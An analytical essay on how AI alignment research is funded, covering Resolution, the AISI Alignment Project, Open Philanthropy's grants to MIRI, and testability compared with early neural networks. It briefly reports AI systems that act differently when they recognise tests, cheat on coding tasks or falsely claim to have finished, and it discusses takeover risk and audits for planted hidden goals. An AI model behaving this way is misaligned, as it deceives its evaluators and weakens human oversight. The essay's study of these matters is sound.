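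Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, launched in June 2026. Resolution is looking for theoretical reasons to be confident that an AI system will stay safe in situations nobody has tested. Its founders plan to pursue several research directions at once, and its launch announcement says that all of them could fail. The grant was for $160 million, whereas the neural computation program's entire ten-year budget was about C$10 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

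Resolution will get $108 million of the $160 million in any case. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Those conditions measure how fast the organization is growing, which can happen even if its ideas are unsound. The founders have said little publicly about what results should count against any of their research directions.

Coefficient Giving is hurrying because its staff think AI could transform society within a few years. They also expect much more philanthropic money to arrive soon, and think organizations need time to grow before they can use it well.

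### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, philanthropies and companies. CIFAR is one of the backers. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million each.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants sought funding. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5 percent of applicants and about 59 percent of those shortlisted. Expert reviewers and a board made the final choice.

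UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria. A proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team must appear able to deliver it. It has to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This can be harder on untested ideas than averaging the scores would be, because strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. Suppose a proposal has a 95 percent chance of passing each of four criteria but only a 30 percent chance on feasibility, because nobody can yet predict its results. If the judgments are independent, its overall chance is 0.95⁴ × 0.3, or about 24 percent. Even if it were certain to pass the other four, its chance would rise only to 30 percent.

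Each shortlisted applicant works with an AISI researcher who helps improve the proposal. That researcher has no vote on funding, which AISI says is to avoid "advocacy bias". At ARPA-E, the person who knows a proposal best usually decides whether to fund it. AISI's rule prevents favoritism, but it also denies a vote to the person most likely to argue for an unusual proposal.

The terms are those of a strict project grant. AISI recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months when it pays directly. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. If they can't finish the project, the funders may ask for some of the money back. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

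The 60 winners are still a varied group, including economists who study how rules and incentives shape behavior and physicists who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checking part is trained to have as few goals of its own as possible.

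It is less clear whether any of them can continue after the first grant. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and AISI expected to open it that summer. AISI now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but several members of the team that ran the Alignment Project left for Resolution that year, which may have contributed.

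### Smaller funders

Two of the project's other backers have programs of their own. Canada set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs the part of the institute's research in which academics propose the topics. ARIA, a British agency that gives its program directors wide freedom, has a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The program aims to use mathematical proofs to keep AI systems within safe limits.

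Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds mostly academic research. According to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, it offers one- to three-year grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, to applicants anywhere in the world.

Regranting funds give individuals a budget to distribute on their own judgment, so an applicant needs to convince only one person, as with a golden ticket. Manifund, the most active, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and can pay within days. The Long-Term Future Fund also backs individuals and new projects, with grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

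| Funder | Sum | Typical grant | Who chooses | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 (expected) | Two or three years for recent large grants | Lead grantmaker and usually one colleague | Mostly organizations, including their computing |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in first round | £50,000 to £1 million, 6 to 24 months | Expert reviewers and a board | Projects, with computing and expert advice |
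| Schmidt Sciences | About $20 million in 2026 (estimate) | Up to $5 million or more, one to three years | The foundation, after an open call | Research projects |
| Manifund | About $6 million in 2026 (estimate) | About $26,000 | Individual regrantors | People and small projects |

CIFAR promised five years of funding in 2004, but none of these funders routinely does so. To renew their funding, grantees mostly have to ask again. The Alignment Project may give a project extra money but doesn't guarantee it, and Coefficient Giving decides on renewals case by case.

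### Eleven funders, or fewer than three

Eleven funders sounds like plenty of chances for an unpopular proposal, but most of them are tiny beside the largest. A standard way to allow for this is the effective number of funders,

N = 1/Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is each funder's share of the total. Two equal funders give N = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one of the two provides 90 percent of the money, N falls to about 1.2. With the bulletin's figures, N was about 1.8 in 2025 and will be about 2.7 in 2026. Most of the rise comes from two sources, Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and the new OpenAI Foundation.

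The funders are even less independent than that. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also helped start Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Moskovitz contributed to as well. Much of the money that funders hope for next would come from the AI industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Only some of that would go to AI safety. The System Development Foundation's grants also had to wait for a share sale. If the AI companies' value collapsed, several funders might have to cut back at once, and so might the companies' own alignment teams.

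Researchers can protect themselves somewhat by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in 2025 with backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution, by contrast, has started with a single funder.

### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving's tolerance for failure goes back to *Hits-based giving*, an April 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organization was open to work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value is high enough. He had no preference between a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 on average.

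Karnofsky suspected that riskier giving would often turn out better, because a few enormous successes seem to account for much of what philanthropy has achieved. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks, since they needn't make a profit or justify every decision to the public.

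In the essay, Karnofsky argues that a funder looking for hits should do without several ordinary safeguards. It shouldn't require strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, although he considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It should let the person who knows most about a subject decide, since a compromise among many people is unlikely to produce anything extraordinary. It should also accept some conflicts of interest. Karnofsky was friends with many people in the field and lived with some of them. He thought excluding them would do more harm than good, as long as the organization disclosed the connections and looked hard for opposing views.

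His historical examples have the same weakness as CIFAR's story, since people remember the long shots that worked. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count how many long shots succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Such a study would need many grants to be informative. If each of 20 grants has a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, there is a 12 percent chance that none will, so a funder with no hits after 20 grants could have been unlucky. Hits are also hard to define in alignment research, because people disagree about which results would make a more capable system safe.

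### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A few months after the essay, Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund a research group that most of its advisers doubted, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, founded in 2000, was among the first organizations to describe the alignment problem in detail. Since 2013 it had concentrated on "agent foundations", a mathematical program about how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One question was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Nobody could use an existing AI system to test whether the answers made AI safer.

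Open Philanthropy therefore asked experts to read the work. MIRI submitted five recent results. Four technical advisers took part, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program, and the advisers and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

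The readers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was one paper that its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

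The sample was not the strongest MIRI could have offered, because Open Philanthropy had asked for papers that favored newer staff. It wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers without time for long discussions would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

If that prediction was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence against MIRI's direction. Suppose the direction had a 10 percent chance of being valuable, and a typical reader had an 80 percent chance of being unimpressed if it was valuable and a 95 percent chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, one bad review lowers the probability that the direction is valuable from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, while one enthusiastic review raises it to about 31 percent. An enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if many people have read the work, because with twelve independent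 readers, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will be impressed by research that has no value.

Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It considered giving the maximum for two years but settled on $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment, the value of having people who thought differently from the rest of the field, and MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and planned to double its research team again.

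The page also states what would justify renewal after two years, which is unusual. MIRI would need to make a stronger and more easily evaluated case that its research was relevant, produce impressive results from a newer machine learning program, or offer some other new benefit, which could cover almost anything.

| Year | Grant | Length | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgment after the technical reviews |
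| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff judgment, after one very positive new review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

The four grants come to $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains the first big increase. A machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety, and whom the field regarded as outstanding, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", its answer to the question about probabilities. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a firmer basis for thinking that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement.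 This is close to the single-supporter rule, although Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't usually give so much based on one review.

The later increases are harder to explain. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes the pros and cons as largely unchanged and leaves the amount to a committee. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020, when the amount nearly tripled. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo provided $1.46 million of that money. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grants would cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for the next two years. Neither explanation mentions the 2016 conditions, so an outsider can't tell whether MIRI met them. Setting a sum by combining a committee's judgments is also hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's advice to let the best-informed person decide.

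In December 2020 MIRI said that a newer line of research, begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had come to think that anyone's alignment research was extremely unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still held a similar view in August 2026, when he debated Irving. In *Transcript*, the forum user gustaf (2026) records him saying that aligning superintelligent AI is "beyond the reach of current human institutions", a claim with which Irving strongly disagreed.

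MIRI therefore concludes that time is too short, not that agent foundations was the wrong direction. Its critics among the advisers can point out that all the leading AI systems are now based on deep learning, the case in which they expected MIRI's work to be least useful. Resolution's founders take a middle position. They list agent foundations among their interests and expect some of its ideas to work when combined with methods for today's models.

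On its 2016 page, Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with inspiring and assisting other researchers who went on to do useful work. If that was the main benefit of funding MIRI, the reviews of its papers couldn't have measured it. But a funder could say the same of almost any group that attracts bright people, so it isn't a good reason on its own to continue funding.

### Company alignment teams

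Companies can give alignment researchers the most advanced models and far more computing power than most nonprofits could buy, but they can also take both away. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, ten months into that commitment, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his group had struggled to get computing power. This reversal came much faster than any LeCun experienced at AT&T.

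OpenAI still does alignment research and has started to pay outsiders to do more. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's first £27 million, and said that no single organization could make advanced AI safe. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, may give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to the bulletin's estimate. It gave nothing in 2025. Funding outside researchers gives alignment work some protection against another reorganization at OpenAI, but not against a fall in the company's value.

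Companies have also begun to use some of the results. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when AISI started working on AI systems that resist control, no developer had safeguards against them. OpenAI and Anthropic now run monitors that look for signs of such resistance.

### What goes unfunded

When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take". He writes that companies have an advantage in work that needs their largest models, but that their staff easily come to see that work as the only kind that matters, partly because of culture and some groupthink. Resolution's launch announcement also says that company safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It claims that before Resolution there was no large alignment organization focused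 on theory.

Both documents come largely from the same man, who was starting an organization to fill the gap he describes. He has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, so his view is informed, but it is not a survey. Coefficient Giving gave him $160 million, so it evidently agrees at least in part. The Alignment Project's roughly 740 rejections don't show whether he is right either, because AISI has not said how many of those proposals it would have funded with more money. If a funder published the subjects and scores of rejected proposals, others could check which directions repeatedly go unfunded.

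Alignment research may now be limited more by a shortage of people than of money. Coefficient Giving says it will still turn down some good proposals, but that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time limits its growth. Through *Project Tailwind* (2026), it is looking for founders to take on problems that "no one owns". Resolution also names the scarcity of experienced researchers as an obstacle, and admits that its own hiring may make this worse.

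Newcomers with ideas of their own may find it hardest to get support. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and worries that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has often backed individual newcomers, is reorganizing and warns of delays. EA Funds, which runs it, is starting another fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that donors should give now even if much more money is coming. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, began making small grants in 2026 and hopes to give about $4 million that year, which is less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

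## Does the lesson carry over to alignment research?

People who want funders to be patient with alignment research can point to neural networks. Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. Funders backed neural networks for years before anyone could show that they would work.
2. That was reasonable at the time, not only in hindsight.
3. Alignment research is now in a similar position.
4. Funders should therefore support it patiently, without demanding early proof.

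The history supports this argument less than it first appears to, because much alignment research is easier to test than the argument's proponents assume, and the rest is harder to test than neural networks ever were.

### Neural networks always had error rates

Funders of neural networks always had some evidence of how well the networks worked. Anyone could train one on MNIST, count its mistakes and compare the count with a support vector machine's. Supporters and skeptics accepted the counts even when they disagreed about what the counts meant. Because of Malik's challenge to Hinton, they also knew roughly what a decisive test would look like before they had one.

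A defender of the argument can correctly reply that error rates on digits didn't settle the important question, which was what would happen with far more data and computing power. A weaker version of the premise therefore holds. Funders backed neural networks before a decisive test was possible, but they had interim evidence. CIFAR's example doesn't support funding a direction that produces no measurable results at all.

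### Was it a reasonable bet in 2004?

Supporters of neural networks also had a reason for hope that didn't depend on any dataset. Brains are networks of neurons that learn from experience, and they recognize objects very well, so at least one kind of network can do it. But this didn't show that artificial neurons, which are much simpler than real ones, would be good enough, or that anyone could afford a large enough network.

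The bet was also cheap. Suppose a funder in 2004 thought that CIFAR's first C$2.5 million had a 1 percent chance of bringing forward by one year a technology worth C$1 billion a year. The expected benefit would have been C$10 million, four times the cost. At 0.1 percent, it would have been only C$1 million, making the program a poor investment. Nobody could have calculated which figure was right, but the example of the brain, the results on handwritten digits and the members' earlier work made the higher guess defensible even without knowing what would happen in 2012.

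Alignment research has no existence proof as good as the brain. The closest is people, some of whom are both very capable and reliably decent. But nobody designed their values, and there is no example of a group reliably directing something much more capable than itself. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) discusses enhancing human researchers, for instance by emulating their brains on computers, partly because the enhanced researchers might have human-like values by default. AI developers would have to learn how to instill such values.

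Alignment research could bring a much larger benefit than better image recognition, which makes the expected-value calculation easier to abuse. If success could save most of humanity, even a tiny chance of success will justify almost any grant. The calculation may persuade a funder to support alignment research in general, but it gives little help in choosing a direction.

### A failed method can look like a successful one

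Everyone could see when a neural network failed to recognize photographs, but a failed alignment method may give the same results as a successful one until its failure has serious consequences.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent because it had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with recognizing tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. A funder who had relied on the 0 percent figure would have thought the misbehavior was fixed. The 8 percent figure is also uncertain, because altering a model's internals can have side effects.

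Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a similar warning in Toronto in November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful system.

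Running more tests helps less when the tests may share a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper has a 30 percent chance of missing such goals, and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that hides the goals, the chance that they all miss them is at least 1 in 20.

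Mistakes in alignment research may also be harder to undo. CIFAR's members lost little except time and money in the years they spent on layer-by-layer training. Carlsmith draws the same contrast between alignment research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Developers can repeat a failed training run, but they may not get another chance if they release a dangerous system because the argument for its safety was flawed. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that revenue from AI is a fairly objective check on capabilities, while people can check alignment only with their own fallible judgment.

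### Alignment work that has tests

Some alignment failures are easy to see, though. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. A researcher with an idea for reducing such behavior can quickly find out whether it works on today's models.

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it. The table applies his categories to both fields.

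| How people judge the work | Question about neural networks | Question about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A number improves | How many digits does the network misread? | How often does the model cheat on coding tasks? |
| Experiments or proofs | Do larger networks get stuck less often? | Can auditors find a goal planted in a model? |
| Argument alone | Does the brain's success mean artificial networks will succeed? | Would a safety plan work on systems more capable than people? |

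Carlsmith calls work in the bottom row conceptual research. He is least confident about evaluating it, because people have a poor record of settling questions in fields such as philosophy by thinking and arguing.

Some of the best tests use flaws that researchers have planted deliberately. In work by Marks and colleagues that Google DeepMind describes, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to uncover it. Because the first group knew the goal, they could tell when a method had failed to find it. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one a model developed by itself. Google DeepMind also warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

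Researchers can also test supervision on questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests assigning one AI system to argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then checking whether a judge who doesn't know the subject picks the true one. He also suggests withholding recent string theory results from an AI system's training data. Physicists from other specialties would then try to reproduce the results with the system's help, although they couldn't judge its work directly.

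Mathematicians can check a theorem's proof, but a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem matters for safety. Carlsmith classifies research on reasoning under logical uncertainty, the subject of MIRI's logical induction paper, as conceptual. When Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed MIRI's work, they had difficulty judging whether it mattered for safety.

It isn't clear how much of the field these tests cover. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) finds that the technical categories with the most staff are interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group of mostly experimental research. Testable work is therefore a large part of the field and may be most of it, but surveys probably overstate its share. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey with about 800 links, is meant to include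 early-stage ideas, but by its own account it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already write papers about.

Funders can judge testable alignment work by its results, so they don't need the history of neural networks to justify it. That history is less encouraging for conceptual work than it seems, because conceptual work has no equivalent of an error rate and no agreed test of success.

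The comparison fits best when a conceptual research direction later becomes testable. Carlsmith notes that better AI systems have let researchers test hypotheses from older, more theoretical work on deceptive AI and on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. People who had worked on those questions early had ideas ready to try, much as CIFAR's members did when ImageNet was released.

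Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, thinks researchers should usually wait for more capable models if the best available tests are extremely limited. Waiting would have been tolerable for neural networks, because CIFAR probably brought their breakthrough forward by only a few years. Alignment researchers may have less time to wait. If a method can first be tested only a year before models need it, a group that starts from scratch at that point will probably be too late.

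### Three years or eight

CIFAR's bet took eight years to succeed, from 2004 to 2012, but alignment research may have less time. Christiano opened the lectures Hinton hosted in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

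If the risk is the same every year, it is easy to calculate the chance that a research project finishes before a takeover.

| Risk per year | Two-year project | Five-year project | Eight-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 6% |

If the chance of a takeover stayed at 10 percent a year, an eight-year project would have a 43 percent chance of finishing before one happened, so Christiano's estimate for the coming year doesn't by itself rule out long projects. But a steady 10 percent adds up to only 27 percent over three years, and he may have a higher figure in mind. The project would also have to finish early enough for developers to use its results.

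Short timelines are a reason to shorten projects, but may also be a reason to fund more directions. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A funder who agrees shouldn't put everything into the most popular approach simply because time is short.

Christiano also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. If slower development cut the yearly risk from 30 percent to 10 percent, an eight-year project would become about seven times as likely to finish in time. Someone who cares about research that takes years might therefore do more good by helping to slow AI development than by funding another grant.

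Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to change society more slowly. They think capabilities will keep improving quickly but people and organizations will take longer to adapt. Two of them set out this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their huge effects.

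Their forecast supports patience only if the danger also arrives slowly. If AI does most of its harm through widespread use, alignment researchers can use the time that hospitals, banks and governments take to adopt it. If a single very capable system inside a company could take over, slow adoption elsewhere gives much less protection. Kapoor and colleagues also consider alignment only one of many defenses, and think society's resilience is the most neglected. A funder who accepts their view has more time for patient alignment research but less reason to make it the priority.

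### Can AI research assistants shorten the wait?

AI systems might do eight years of research in much less time. Many alignment research tasks, such as writing and debugging code, are ordinary software engineering, as *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out.

The saving depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a project would take people eight years, and AI assistants do the checkable part ten times as fast but don't help with the rest. If a share s of the work is checkable and the parts must follow one another, the project takes

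T = 8 × (s/10 + 1 − s)

years. That is about 2.2 years if 80 percent of the work is checkable, but 6.6 years if only 20 percent is. Making the assistants a thousand times as fast would hardly help in the second case, because people would still need 6.4 years for their part.

The assumption that AI can't help with the rest is too strong. Carlsmith says current systems are already useful for thinking through conceptual questions. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, and newer systems may do better.

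Carlsmith proposes automating the testable work first. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking AI's work, including the debates between AI systems, and people could use the best of those methods to supervise conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build automated researchers as good as the top human experts without first making a major conceptual breakthrough. But he warns that there may not be enough time, even with such researchers.

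Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more of the research, people will act more like a funding body judging the results of a grant. They also list dividing resources among research directions as a task at which human judgment is systematically flawed. Faster research could leave people with many more results and no better way to choose between directions.

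Automation therefore helps least with the conceptual directions that most need patient funding. But if conceptual questions are going to delay everything else, funders have a reason to put people to work on them now.

### When patience protects weak work

A patient funder may also keep paying for research that never faces a serious test. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this has happened with attempts to explain AI systems by working out what their individual parts do. It says that more than a decade of this work has yielded almost nothing and recommends spending less on it.

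One example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. The highlights often looked sensible to people. But in 2020 researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps from one technique hardly changed, so those maps could not have been showing much of what the network had learned. A funder could have asked for this simple test at the start.

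Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break down a network's internal activity into recognizable concepts. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the network's activity using few concepts. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. The team learned far more by trying the tools on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted, mostly wrongly, that detectors built with sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data. The tools did help researchers discover things nobody had known to look for. The team has cut back its work on them and now recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration, then finding a task that tests the result. Its own limit is two weeks, but it says the ideal length will vary.

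AI Frontiers also uses the history of AI to argue against interpretability. It describes an old division between "neats", who wanted AI to follow clear principles, and "scruffies", who accepted whatever worked. Early neural network researchers counted as scruffies, and their messy systems prevailed. On this view, people who hope to find tidy mechanisms inside a neural network are repeating the neats' mistake.

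The comparison is clever but doesn't prove much, because a funder who dropped every direction with a disappointing record would also have dropped neural networks in 2004. The essay also comes from a researcher who has worked on a rival way of studying AI systems. Still, neural networks had beaten other methods at reading digits by then, whereas sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

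A forum post titled *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the opposite complaint about Google DeepMind's approach. It argues that measuring a field's progress by practical tasks crowds out the slower effort to understand the systems. Neural network researchers seldom faced this choice, because they wanted their networks to make fewer mistakes, which they could count directly. In alignment research, a system's score can improve without the system becoming safer, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. Funders who demand constant improvement on a test could therefore drive out some valuable work, but without any tests they would protect work like the saliency maps.

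Sustaining a doubtful research direction may require only enough money for a few capable people to continue. CIFAR kept several neural network groups in contact with very little money. Interpretability is already one of the largest parts of technical AI safety, so a funder could cut its spending on interpretability a good deal without ending the direction.

### Two proposals

Imagine that a team asks for $3 million over three years to detect hidden goals by examining a model's internal activity. The team proposes a test for the end of the first year. An outside group will plant a different goal in each of ten models, and the team will try to identify them. Simply questioning the models is expected to reveal three of the goals. The team says it should find at least seven.

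That is a good interim sign. If the new method really finds 80 percent of planted goals, it has about an 88 percent chance of passing. If it is no better than questioning, its chance is about 1 percent. The outside group should also include some unaltered models, since a method that reports hidden goals in every model is useless. In the second year, the team should repeat the test on models good at recognizing tests.

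The funder should pay for this proposal and judge it mainly by those results. If the method fails, the team should get one chance to explain why and try again before the funder moves the money elsewhere. The funder should be more patient only if the team needs a kind of model that doesn't exist yet, in which case the deadline should depend on when that model becomes available. If the method passes, the funder should remember that the method has found only flaws that people planted.

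The second proposal comes from three mathematicians who want $500,000 a year for five years to study when an AI system that behaves well under human supervision would still behave well after it becomes more capable than its supervisors. They expect to prove theorems but can't name any result within five years that would show whether the theorems apply to real systems.

The history of neural networks gives this proposal only modest support. It shows that a direction can be sound before anyone can test it fully, but neural network researchers in 2004 had error rates, the example of the brain and a clear idea of what would count as success. The mathematicians have none of these. A funder who thinks the yearly risk of takeover is 30 percent would also put their chance of finishing in time at only 17 percent.

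The funder could still reasonably say yes, provided the mathematicians are very good and few others are working on the question. It can lose at most $2.5 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. It should promise funding for the full five years, but no longer. It should also ask the mathematicians to publish unfinished work, in case someone needs it sooner, and to list, with a skeptic's help, which facts about real AI systems would make their theorems irrelevant. If better models make one of those facts testable in the third year, somebody should test it, and the funder should use the result to decide whether to renew.
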